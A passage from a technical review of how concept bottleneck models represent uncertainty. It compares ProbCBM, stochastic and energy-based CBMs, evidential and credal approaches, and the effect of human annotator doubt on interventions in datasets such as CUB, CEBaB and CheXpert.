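*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* reports that p(1 − p) rose more consistently than ProbCBM's spread, both for the CBM with the new loss and for an ordinary CBM. ProbCBM's spread seemed to fluctuate at random whether or not the bird was visible. The two CBMs differed only modestly overall, although the ordinary one's increases were concentrated on a few concepts. The ordinary CBM is the better comparison because it wasn't trained with a loss that makes its probabilities less confident.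 Its result also most clearly contradicts that of Kim and colleagues, who found that ProbCBM's spread responded to hidden pixels more often than an ordinary CBM's entropy did.

Differences between the trained networks are a more likely cause than the choice of formula. The 2025 paper mostly trained ProbCBM jointly and didn't tune the settings specific to it, whereas Kim and colleagues trained the concept predictor first. Joint training lets the class loss influence the distributions, and it changed the model's performance. On AwA2, class accuracy was 86.0% with joint training and 89.1% with sequential training. The formula probably isn't the cause because entropy and p(1 − p) rise and fall together, as do the geometric mean and the product, so choosing one over the other doesn't change whether a single concept's uncertainty went up.

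The two versions of ProbCBM also differ greatly in size. Kim and colleagues' version had 12.5 million parameters, and the concept embedding model they compared it with had 15.6 million. In the 2025 paper, ProbCBM had 89.8 million and the concept embedding model had 25.7 million. A larger image network explains the concept embedding model's growth but not ProbCBM's sevenfold growth, so the parts that produce the distributions were probably very different. Because the labels constrain the spread only indirectly, two versions could predict concepts about equally well but have spreads that behave differently.

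Using training images is another problem, because the network may have partly memorised them, and its response to a block may then be a poor guide to how it would respond on new photographs. A randomly placed block can also miss the bird, in which case there is no reason for uncertainty to rise.

The 2025 result is good evidence that ProbCBM's spread isn't reliable across implementations, but it doesn't show that spread is a worse measure than p(1 − p) in general. To show that, researchers would need to take one trained model, hide a known part of the bird in test images, and check whether each score rises for the concepts about that part and stays the same for the others. They should also check which score better predicts the model's errors, something neither occlusion test measured.

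### Concepts that vary together

Even a perfect score for each concept would leave something out. Suppose "yellow belly" and "yellow crown" each have a probability of 0.5. The two concepts might be independent, or they might always go together:

| | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yellow belly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of yellow crown | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of both | 0.25 | 0.5 |
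| Probability of exactly one | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum of the separate entropies | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Entropy of the pair | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Every measure computed on one concept at a time gives the same result in both columns. But in the second column, a species that requires both features is twice as probable, and a species with a yellow belly and a dark crown is impossible. A person's answer also provides more information when the concepts always go together, because confirming the yellow belly settles the crown as well. If the concepts are independent, the probability for the crown stays at 0.5.

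ProbCBM can't express this difference, because it gives each concept its own separate distribution. The Stochastic CBM (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues can. It places a single Gaussian over the logits of all the concepts, where a logit is the raw score that the sigmoid turns into a probability:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), with P(cᵢ = 1 | ηᵢ) = σ(ηᵢ)

The matrix Σ has a row and a column for every concept. Its diagonal holds the variance of each logit, and the other entries hold the covariances, which measure how much two logits rise and fall together. For example, if the logits for belly and crown both have mean 0 and variance 4, with a covariance of 3, each concept has a probability of 0.5 and the probability of both is about 0.33. This joint probability lies between the values in the two columns of the table.

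Vandenhirtz and colleagues fit the Gaussian by drawing 100 sets of logits for each training image and training the model so that these draws give the whole set of concept labels a high joint probability. If two concepts tend to be mispredicted in the same direction, a positive covariance raises that probability. The labels therefore provide direct evidence about the covariances, but not about the width of a ProbCBM distribution. A penalty on the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ discourages dependencies that the data don't support. The amortised version of the model predicts a new Σ for each image, while the global version learns one Σ for the whole dataset.

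### Correcting one concept and updating the rest

When a person corrects a concept in an ordinary CBM, the other concepts stay as they were. An SCBM updates them using the standard formula for a conditional Gaussian. Let S be the set of corrected concepts, R the rest, and η′ the new logits for S. The new mean and covariance for the rest are

μ̄ = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S)

Σ̄ = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

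The first formula shifts the other logits in proportion to their covariance with the corrected ones. The second reduces their variance because the correction provides information about them.

The formula needs a logit, however, and a person supplies only a yes or a no. Koh and colleagues used the 5th-percentile logit for a no and the 95th for a yes, but in an SCBM these values can move the logit in the wrong direction. If the model's logit for "yellow belly" is already 4 and the 95th percentile is 3, a person who confirms the yellow belly lowers the logit by 1, and the update then makes a yellow crown less probable.

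Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the η′ that makes the person's answers as probable as possible, subject to two limits. Each logit may only move in the direction of the answer, and together they must stay within a 99% confidence region around the model's prediction:

(η′ − μ_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′ − μ_S) ≤ χ²(d, 0.99)

Here d is the number of corrected concepts and χ² is the cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. For one concept, the cut-off is 6.63, so the rule moves the logit by √6.63 ≈ 2.58 standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviation is 2, so the logit for "yellow belly" goes from 0 to 5.15. The mean for "yellow crown" becomes (3/4) × 5.15 = 3.86 and its variance falls from 4 to 1.75, so the probability of a yellow crown is about 0.96.

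This change is much larger than the model's joint distribution implies. The probability of both concepts is about 0.33 and the probability of a yellow belly is 0.5, so the probability of a yellow crown given a yellow belly is only about 0.65. The rule gives a larger change because it treats the person as having reported an extreme logit, when they have only said that the belly is yellow. It also moves a single logit by the same 2.58 standard deviations when the person confirms a concept that the model had already given a probability near 1. The rule may still help the model reach the right class, but the concept probabilities after a correction shouldn't be read as calibrated estimates.

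Before any correction, SCBMs were about as accurate as the alternatives. On CUB, the amortised version predicted 95.2% of concepts and 69.9% of species correctly, compared with 95.0% and 67.7% for a hard CBM. Of the five models, it also had the best-calibrated concept probabilities on CUB and CIFAR-10. On the synthetic data, it came second to the model by Havasi and colleagues, which predicts each concept from the ones before it. That model took 15 times as long as an SCBM to make predictions on CUB.

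SCBMs showed their main benefit when Vandenhirtz and colleagues simulated corrections, starting with the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5. After a few corrections, SCBMs' concept and class accuracy had improved faster than the other models'. The sequential model caught up or overtook them only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute to its class predictor having been trained on true concepts. SCBMs also kept their lead on CIFAR-100 with 892 concepts. But the size of Σ grows with the square of the number of concepts, from 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts to 398,278 for 892.

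The CUB labels probably make these gains look larger than they would be with labels for individual photographs. Since every bird of a species has the same labels, any correction is evidence about the species, and so about all the other labels. If a person confirms a yellow belly, the model may become more confident that the bird has a yellow crown, even when the photograph doesn't show the crown. The simulation counts this as an improvement because the species is labelled as having a yellow crown.

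### Adding the covariance to an existing model

An organisation with a trained CBM may not want to replace it. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) freeze such a model, use its concept logits as the means of the Gaussian, and train only a small added module that predicts the covariance. They tried training this module with the ordinary SCBM loss and, separately, with a loss calculated after correcting random sets of concepts.

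They tested both on CUB with a single global covariance matrix. The intervention score in the table is the area under the curve of class accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

| Model | Class accuracy | Intervention score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 s |
| SCBM trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 s |
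| Post-hoc, ordinary loss | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 s |
| Post-hoc, with corrections in training | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 s |

Concept accuracy was 94.9% for the ordinary CBM and both post-hoc versions. One would expect little change, because averaging over a Gaussian centred on the original logit pulls a probability towards 0.5 but can't move it past 0.5.

Training the module takes only 740 seconds, but this saves time only if the CBM already exists. Training the CBM as well brings the total to 7,944 seconds, nearly as long as training an SCBM. The SCBM may also have been a weak baseline for accuracy. It reached 65.5% in this experiment, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues reported 68.2% for their global version on the same dataset. Even so, with only a few corrections, which is the most realistic case, the SCBM did better than the post-hoc model with the ordinary loss. The post-hoc version that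 included corrections in training overtook the SCBM in class accuracy only after about 20 corrections.

Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that switching the module off restores the original CBM's predictions exactly. A hospital could therefore keep a model that a regulator has approved and use the covariance only when a doctor corrects a concept.

### Joint probabilities without a Gaussian

A Gaussian describes dependencies through pairs of logits, and the link within each pair is linear. Some relations between concepts don't fit this form, such as a crown that is black only when exactly one of two other features is present. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a more flexible approach. Their model assigns an energy to each combination of input x, concepts c and class y, with lower energy for combinations that fit together well:

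E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ₁ E_concept(x, c) + λ₂ E_global(c, y)

Three neural networks supply the three terms, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−E), so one model can provide several kinds of joint and conditional probabilities. For example, it can estimate the probability of a yellow belly after a person has confirmed a yellow breast, or the probability of a black crown given a black bill and the species Kentucky Warbler. An SCBM's Gaussian doesn't directly provide the second probability because it covers only the concepts.

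This flexibility makes it impractical to turn energies into exact probabilities, because the model would have to add up exp(−E) over every combination of concepts and classes. With 112 yes-or-no concepts and 200 species, there are about 10³⁶ combinations. Xu and colleagues therefore use only a sample of them to train the global network. To make a prediction, they search for the concept values and class with the lowest energy, allowing values between 0 and 1 during the search, and then round the result. This gives a single best combination of concepts, so a user who wants to know how uncertain it is has to calculate the conditional probabilities separately.

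## Uncertainty about the probability itself

A model can assign a concept a probability of 0.5 based on a lot of evidence or almost none. Some researchers therefore want models to report both the probability and how well supported it is.

Suppose five predictors estimate the probability that a bird has a long tail. For one photograph they give 0.45, 0.475, 0.5, 0.525 and 0.55. For another they give 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Both sets average 0.5, but their variances are 0.00125 and 0.08. Ideally, the estimates would be close together for photograph C, where the predictors have all learned that people disagree about medium-length tails, and spread out for photograph B, where the species is unfamiliar and nothing in the training data makes the predictors agree.

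This kind of spread is easier to interpret than ProbCBM's because it is a range of probabilities, whereas ProbCBM's is a region of a network's internal space. Researchers have produced it either by training one network to output a distribution over the probability (evidential models) or by training several predictors and reporting the interval their predictions cover (credal models).

### A Beta distribution for each concept

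Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models*, took the evidential route with a model called evi-CEM. For each concept, the network outputs two numbers, α and β, which are both at least 1. The amount by which α exceeds 1 stands for evidence that the concept is present, and the amount by which β exceeds 1 stands for evidence that it is absent. Together they define a Beta distribution, which here covers the possible values of the concept's probability. Its mean serves as the concept probability, and a second formula gives the uncertainty u:

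mean = α / (α + β)

u = 2 / (α + β)

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Mean | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 49 | 49 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The formula for u comes from subjective logic, a theory that represents an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which sum to 1. In the last row, belief is 7/10, disbelief is 1/10 and the remaining 2/10 is u. The mean is the belief plus half of the uncertainty, or 0.8. The network produces these numbers from a single image, without counting anything, so whether they behave like counts depends on the training.

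The rest of the model follows the concept embedding model, in which each concept has one vector for "present" and another for "absent". Evi-CEM mixes the two vectors in the ratio of α to β and passes the result to the class predictor. The total amount of evidence doesn't affect the mixing weights, so a concept with no evidence gets the same weights as one with 49 units of evidence for it and 49 against it.

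Gao and colleagues tested evi-CEM on 3,218 photographs of skin disease that dermatologists had labelled with concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". They kept the 22 concepts that appeared in at least 50 photographs. The model had to classify each photograph as malignant, benign or non-neoplastic (not a tumour). In the table, AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

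| Model | Concept AUC | Diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 69.2 | 76.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 71.0 | 78.6 |
| ProbCBM | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| Evi-CEM | 80.5 | 77.3 |

Evi-CEM predicted the concepts much better than the others and was about average at diagnosis. But better concept predictions don't show that u is a good measure of uncertainty. Gao and colleagues motivate the model by the overconfidence of earlier ones, yet they report neither calibration error nor a test of whether u is higher for wrong concept predictions. Their evidence about u is indirect. In their simulation of a doctor's corrections, correcting the concepts with the highest u improved diagnosis faster than correcting concepts chosen at random.

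They also used u to find concepts with bad training labels. In this experiment, the labels came from MONET, a vision-language model for dermatology. After a first round of training, they flagged concepts with u of at least 0.6, collected 50 positive and 50 negative images for each, and used these to correct MONET's labels. Concept AUC rose from 72.9 to 78.6. Some of that gain must come from the extra labelled images, and they did not compare this method with flagging concepts at random.

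### Whether the evidence reflects what the model knows

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model sees more data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that for many evidential methods it doesn't. Suppose a concept is present in a share q of the images that look alike to the model. If the model minimises its training loss perfectly, these methods give

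α = 1 + q/λ and β = 1 + (1 − q)/λ

where λ is a setting that the designer chooses, the weight of a penalty on confident outputs. It follows that u = 2/(2 + 1/λ). With λ = 0.01, u is about 0.02, whether the model has seen a hundred images or a million. When Shen and colleagues trained such models on larger and larger samples, accuracy rose, but the epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

Evi-CEM's loss is slightly different, because it penalises only the evidence for the wrong answer. For a concept labelled "present", it is

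L = ψ(α + β) − ψ(α) + ln β + 1/β − 1

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function that grows roughly like a logarithm. The first two terms are the usual cross-entropy averaged over the Beta distribution, and the others penalise evidence of absence. For a concept labelled "absent", α and β swap places. Minimising the average of this loss over a group of indistinguishable images gives the following values:

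| Share labelled "present" | α | β | Mean | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| 100% | grows without limit | 1 | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |

The number of images again makes no difference. If annotators split evenly over tails like the one in photograph C, u stays at 0.75 however many such photographs the model trains on. In this idealised case, u depends only on how mixed the labels are, which can already be read from the mean. A real network won't match this ideal exactly, so its u may carry some extra information, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

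The same calculation suggests that the skin experiment flagged concepts to which MONET gave probabilities near 0.5. These probabilities replaced the labels, so such a concept would have a u of about 0.75, above the threshold. A concept to which MONET gave a wrong probability close to 0 or 1 would have a low u and would not be flagged.

Training can also stall. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that evidential models cannot learn from examples to which they assign no evidence, because the training signal vanishes. Evi-CEM seems exposed to this problem, since its evidence function is zero for all negative inputs.

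*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging such models against an ordinary model retrained on many fresh training sets of the same size. An evidential model's distribution for an input should match the variation in the retrained models' predictions for that input. Jürgens and colleagues tested this on simulated yes-or-no labels, where they could draw as many training sets as they liked, by comparing 100 retrained models with networks that output a Beta distribution. The Beta distributions differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Their width depended on the strength of the penalty, which Jürgens and colleagues describe as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples.

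They accept that the order of the scores can still be useful, for example in picking out unfamiliar inputs. Correcting the concept with the highest u is therefore more reasonable than treating 0.6 as a meaningful threshold.

Three members of the evi-CEM team have since co-written a defence of the approach, *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It interprets the evidence as the result of a generalised Bayesian update in which the network supplies "pseudo-counts" in place of real observations. On this account, u measures distributional uncertainty, which is how spread out the label's possible probabilities are, given one fixed network. The paper shows that, when there is plenty of evidence, u is roughly proportional to a standard measure of that spread, the information the label would give about its own probability. For a yes-or-no concept with α = β = 10,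 that information is about 0.024 nats and u is 0.1.

This gives u a clearer definition, but it doesn't answer the main criticism. Liu and colleagues agree that the uncertainty doesn't fall to zero with unlimited data, and their account leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights, which more data would reduce. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to click data, reports a more modest defence, that the method is a useful heuristic and a reasonable proxy for uncertainty, though not an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty.

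*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer concept model from the same laboratory as evi-CEM, keeps the Beta distribution but adds a loss that pushes u towards 1 when a concept prediction is wrong and towards 0 when it is right. This gives u an observable training target. However, the loss gives wrong and right predictions equal total weight, although wrong ones are usually rarer. On its own, it would therefore give a prediction with an average risk of error a u of about 0.5. The loss also uses errors on the training images, which may be less common than errors on new images.

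ReCBM then uses u to limit how much each concept influences related ones. A concept with u = 1 has no influence, and the model can re-estimate it from the others. To train this step, Sui and colleagues flip some concept values and set u to 1 for those concepts. The model therefore learns to repair errors that are already marked, which is easier than finding them.

### Intervals from several concept predictors

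Mukherjee and colleagues used credal sets in CREDENCE, a model for text. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the model treats as possible, and for a yes-or-no concept it is an interval of probabilities. Unlike a Beta distribution, the interval doesn't rank the values inside it, so in [0.6, 0.8] the value 0.7 is no more plausible than 0.6. CREDENCE works in six steps.

1. A pretrained language model, the encoder, turns the text into a list of numbers. In the basic version, the encoder is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.
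2. Five small predictors, called heads, each estimate the probability of every concept from the encoder's output. The heads differ in how many adjustable parameters they have, in how much dropout they get in training, and in how they combine the encoder's outputs for separate words.
3. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form the concept's interval.
4. The variance of the five probabilities is the concept's epistemic uncertainty.
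5. A separate head estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. It learns from labels that mark where human annotators disagreed or could not tell.
6. A linear class predictor takes the average of the five probabilities for each concept and predicts the class.

For the two photographs at the start of this section, the intervals would be [0.45, 0.55] and [0.1, 0.9], with epistemic uncertainties of 0.00125 and 0.08. Because it uses a shared encoder, CREDENCE takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary CBM to make a prediction, whereas five separate CBMs take five times as long.

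### From concept intervals to a class score

Because the class predictor is linear, the intervals can be carried through to the class exactly. The score for a class is

s = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + b

where each w is a weight, each p is a concept probability and b is a constant. If a weight is positive, the score is lowest when that concept's probability is at the bottom of its interval. If a weight is negative, the score is lowest when the probability is at the top. When each probability can vary separately, the lowest possible score comes from choosing the worse end for every concept, and the highest from choosing the better end.

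Take weights of 2 and −1, a constant of zero, and intervals of [0.6, 0.8] and [0.1, 0.3]:

lowest score = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.9

highest score = 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.5

The width of the result is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6, the sum of the concept widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A wide interval on a concept with a small weight therefore adds little to the width of the result. If there are only two classes and this score decides between them, the sigmoid function turns [0.9, 1.5] into a class probability between 0.71 and 0.82.

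These bounds are exact only if every combination of values within the intervals is possible. The heads may support a much narrower range. If one head gives the pair (0.6, 0.1) and the other gives (0.8, 0.3), their scores are 1.1 and 1.3. This range is a third as wide as the calculated one because the interval method does not account for how the two probabilities rise together.

Comparing classes by their separate ranges can also exaggerate the uncertainty. If class A scores 2p + 0.1 and class B scores 2p, with p between 0.2 and 0.8, their ranges are [0.5, 1.7] and [0.4, 1.6], which overlap almost completely even though A scores higher for every value of p. Applying the same arithmetic to the difference between the scores avoids this mistake. None of this affects the accuracy Mukherjee and colleagues report, because CREDENCE chooses its class from the average probabilities.

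### How the scores relate to errors and disagreement

Mukherjee and colleagues checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher when the model was wrong, and whether aleatoric uncertainty was higher when annotators were unsure. They measured both with rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the examples in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The table compares an ensemble of five CBMs with the version of CREDENCE built on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters.

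| Dataset | Error: CREDENCE | Error: CBM ensemble | Disagreement: CREDENCE | Disagreement: CBM ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.287 | 0.189 | 0.785 | 0.356 |
| HateXplain (toxic language) | 0.267 | 0.184 | 0.445 | 0.271 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.198 | 0.118 |

On CEBaB, an ensemble of ordinary classifiers without concepts scored 0.201 on errors, slightly better than the CBM ensemble, and an evidential classifier scored 0.142, worse than both. Larger encoders didn't help much. With Mistral-7B, CREDENCE's correlations on CEBaB were 0.279 and 0.758.

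The correlation with errors is moderate. CREDENCE misclassified 28.4% of the CEBaB reviews, and at that error rate a correlation of 0.287 means a random wrong prediction has a higher epistemic score than a random right one about 68% of the time. The figure for the CBM ensemble is about 62%, and guessing would give 50%. On GoEmotions, CREDENCE reaches only about 54%. The test also averages epistemic uncertainty over all the concepts and compares it with errors in the final class, so it doesn't show that a wide interval for "praises the service" means the model is likely to be wrong about the service.

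CREDENCE's correlation with disagreement is much higher than the baselines', but only CREDENCE was trained on disagreement labels. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the aleatoric head, the correlation on CEBaB fell from 0.785 to 0.356, the same as the CBM ensemble's. The same happened on the other two datasets. The advantage over the baseline therefore seems to come from the extra labels, not from the intervals or the five heads.

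Other ways of training the aleatoric head need no disagreement labels. One based on entropy reached 0.412. The best, at 0.523, has the model predict a variance σ² for each concept by minimising

(p − c)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where c is the ordinary concept label. This is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the model learns which kinds of text make its concept predictions miss. Human disagreement is one cause of such misses, but too little training data is another, so the estimate is less purely aleatoric than one trained on people's answers. The correlation with class errors stayed between 0.279 and 0.287 whichever method they used.

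On CEBaB, Mukherjee and colleagues measured "disagreement" by how often annotators answered "unknown" when asked about a concept, which happened for 25% of the labels on food and 76% of those on noise. But if a review doesn't mention noise, every annotator may answer "unknown", and then they agree completely. This resembles the hidden tail in photograph A more than the disputed one in photograph C. Review lengths support this reading, since reviews with high aleatoric scores averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for those with low scores.

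Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two scores can't be reduced to one because they come from different parameters. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* develops that idea further. Mukherjee and colleagues also use the scores to choose which concepts to correct and to route each review to one of four responses.

### What sets the width of an interval

The width of a CREDENCE interval depends heavily on how the designers made the heads differ. Mukherjee and colleagues varied this on CEBaB while keeping five heads:

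| How the heads differ | Average width | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Identical settings | 0.023 | 0.087 |
| Combining words differently | 0.054 | 0.156 |
| Different amounts of dropout | 0.067 | 0.198 |
| Different numbers of parameters | 0.078 | 0.212 |
| All three | 0.112 | 0.287 |

The average interval became almost five times as wide although the reviews and labels were the same, and class accuracy barely moved, from 71.2% to 71.6%. The number of heads matters too, since adding a head to an existing set can widen the interval but never narrow it. Going from 3 heads to 20 raised the average width from 0.078 to 0.195 and the correlation with error from 0.189 to 0.318. (The paper also lists a width of 0.034 for a single head, which is impossible under its own formula, because the lowest and highest of one number are the same.)

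More varied heads are better at finding errors, which gives the designers good reason to choose them. But an interval of [0.6, 0.8] means only that these five heads gave answers between 0.6 and 0.8, not that the concept is present in 60% to 80% of similar texts. Mukherjee and colleagues don't test how often the true frequency falls inside the interval, which someone would need to know before relying on its endpoints.

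The frozen encoder is another limit. If it gives nearly the same numbers for a sarcastic review as for a sincere one, all five heads get the same misleading input and may agree on the wrong answer, which would make the interval narrow.

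## Uncertainty as human doubt and disagreement

The measures described so far start from a model's outputs, but another view starts from people's judgments. Concepts are human categories, and a tail counts as long because people call tails like it long. On this view, what matters is how uncertain people are, and a model should match that uncertainty. For photograph C, where people disagree about whether a medium-length tail is long, the model should output the share of people who would call it long, and a confident answer either way would be wrong.

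### Doubt, disagreement and "cannot tell"

Researchers can record human uncertainty in a dataset by asking one person for a probability, collecting yes-or-no answers from several people, or letting people answer "cannot tell". Each method captures something the other two can miss.

The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the votes, which *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) applies to image classes. For a yes-or-no concept it is H(p), where p is the share of people who answered yes. If people give probabilities instead of votes, the formula that earlier divided a model's uncertainty can also divide theirs, into the average person's own doubt and the disagreement between people. Suppose five people look at the same tail:

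| Answers | Average | Total | Individual doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five say 60% | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 0 |
| Three say 100%, two say 0% | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 0 | 0.97 bits |

If these people could only vote yes or no, all five in the first row would vote yes, and the vote entropy would be zero even though none of them is sure. A single annotator's probability can express that person's doubt, but it can't show whether other people would disagree. Even five votes give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree. If half of all people would call a tail long, five people chosen at random would all agree about 6% of the time.

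The answer "cannot tell" can mean that a feature isn't visible, which is different from being unsure whether it is present. When leaves hide the tail in photograph A, everyone may agree that it isn't visible, but someone who recognises the species from its beak could answer "cannot tell" and still be 95% sure that the tail is long. Replacing that answer with a probability of 0.5 would misrepresent what they believe.

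Restaurant reviews show how far apart "cannot tell" and disagreement can be. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had five crowd workers label what each review expressed about food, service, ambiance and noise. The options were positive, negative and "can't tell", and a label needed at least three of the five votes to count as the majority. Their counts give these shares:

| Aspect | Majority chose "can't tell" | No majority |
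|---|---|---|
| Food | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| Service | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| Ambiance | 47.2% | 1.9% |
| Noise | 61.7% | 0.8% |

Noise has the most "can't tell" majorities and the fewest labels without a majority. The two columns clearly measure different things, although the last column understates disagreement because a 3–2 split still counts as a majority. Many of the "can't tell" answers result from deliberate edits. Abraham and colleagues had workers edit 2,299 real reviews, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Some edits removed every mention of an aspect, such as the decor, so that nobody could tell what the reviewer thought of it.

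These counts strengthen the earlier doubt about the aleatoric score that Mukherjee and colleagues compared with the rate of "can't tell" answers. The correlation was highest for noise (0.83), the aspect with the fewest contested labels, and lowest for food (0.72). The standard test set would also make real disagreement hard to study. To keep the test labels unambiguous, Abraham and colleagues put any text without a majority label in the training set, along with every other text edited from the same review.

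### What species-level labels hide

The standard CUB labels contain even less information about human uncertainty. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) had images labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Only one worker labelled each image, so the data recorded the workers' confidence but no disagreement between them. The later majority vote within each species removed the confidence as well.

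*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* found that the species labels produced by the vote match the original labels for individual images on about 82% of image–concept pairs. The match rises only to about 84% among labels marked "definitely", which make up about 55% of the total, so hesitant annotators don't account for most of the mismatch.

In 64% to 65% of the mismatches, the annotator saw a concept that the species label marks as absent. The more familiar error, in which a hidden tail is still labelled "long", is less common. Majority voting causes the more common error when birds of one species look different. Suppose males are red, females are brown, and 70% of the photographs show males. Every female is then labelled "red" and not "brown".

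A concept predictor that exactly reproduced the original annotators' labels would therefore score about 82% against the species labels. The models in earlier sections scored about 95%, which they could reach only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. The original labels also contain errors. In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the annotator marked concepts for the body and tail as present, although the form had a "not observable" option.

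### Simulated doubt in digits and x-rays

If people are often unsure, a model that accepts corrections has to cope with unsure answers. Collins and colleagues tested this with CBMs and concept embedding models, first using simulated people. They built a dataset called UMNIST from handwritten digits, in which they could control the amount of uncertainty with a number δ between 0 and 1:

1. Each example contains ten digits, and every digit is a 0 or a 1. The concepts are whether each digit is a 1, and the class is the number of 1s.
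2. For a 1, they draw the concept label at random between 1 − δ and 1. For a 0, they draw it between 0 and δ.
3. They blend each digit with one of the opposite kind in the proportion given by the label. A 1 with the label 0.7 becomes 70% a 1 and 30% a 0.

The models had learned from definite labels (δ = 0), and interventions became much less useful, even at low uncertainty, when the simulated person supplied uncertain values. The drop was especially sharp for the concept embedding model at δ = 0.6.

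Part of that sharp drop comes from simulated answers that are wrong, rather than from the model's trouble with probabilities. When δ is at most 0.5, every simulated answer is on the correct side of 0.5. At δ = 0.6, the label for a 1 can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, so one answer in six is on the wrong side. The chance that all ten answers are on the correct side is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. The losses at lower values of δ are better evidence that the models handle intermediate values badly, because those answers are uncertain but never on the wrong side.

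Training on soft labels helped, within limits. With half the concepts replaced and a test δ of 0.4 or 0.6, models trained with a δ of 0.2 or 0.4 were more accurate than models trained on definite labels. Training with too much uncertainty made them worse, which makes sense because at δ = 1 the labels for 0s and 1s come from the same range and contain no information. In another experiment, Collins and colleagues gave the models labels for only half the concepts. Interventions reduced the CBM's accuracy, and uncertain interventions reduced it further. The concept embedding model performed better.

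They repeated the simulation on CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays labeled for 14 observations. The models had to predict one of these, "No Finding", from the other 13. Again, uncertain interventions helped less, and training on soft labels recovered some of the benefit.

CheXpert also has real "uncertain" labels, which make up about 5% of its labels. The value that Collins and colleagues gave them during training made little difference, partly because there were so few, but the choice of value mattered a lot during interventions. A value of 0 reduced accuracy because the model couldn't distinguish "uncertain" from "absent", and other values worked better. Software extracted the labels from written reports, and Collins and colleagues point out that an "uncertain" label may reflect the extraction rather than a doctor's doubt.

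### What "probably" is worth

The original CUB annotators could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A model needs a number, so someone has to decide what number "probably" stands for. The annotators also gave one mark for a whole group of concepts, such as the possible bill shapes, so it isn't clear which shapes they were unsure about. Collins and colleagues call the doubt narrow if it concerns only a few of the options and broad if it concerns all of them.

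Suppose there are nine bill shapes, and an annotator chooses "dagger" and marks it "probably". Suppose also that a class predictor scores one species as twice the probability of "dagger" minus the probabilities of the other eight shapes, and that the sigmoid function turns this score into a class probability. If the annotator had been certain, the score would be 2 and the class probability 0.88. With "probably", the result depends on the mapping:

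| Value of "probably" | Narrow: one other shape is possible | Broad: all eight are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, probability 0.85 | 1.8 − 8 × 0.1 = 1.0, probability 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, probability 0.75 | 1.4 − 8 × 0.3 = −1.0, probability 0.27 |

The choice between 0.9 and 0.7 makes a modest difference with narrow doubt but reverses the decision with broad doubt. The broad mapping at 0.7 also gives the nine shapes a total probability of 3.1, although a bill can have only one shape.

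Collins and colleagues found the same sensitivity in trained concept embedding models. Changing the value assigned to "probably" sometimes greatly changed accuracy after interventions, and assuming broad doubt could make interventions much less effective. They suggest that this assumption makes annotators look less confident than they were.

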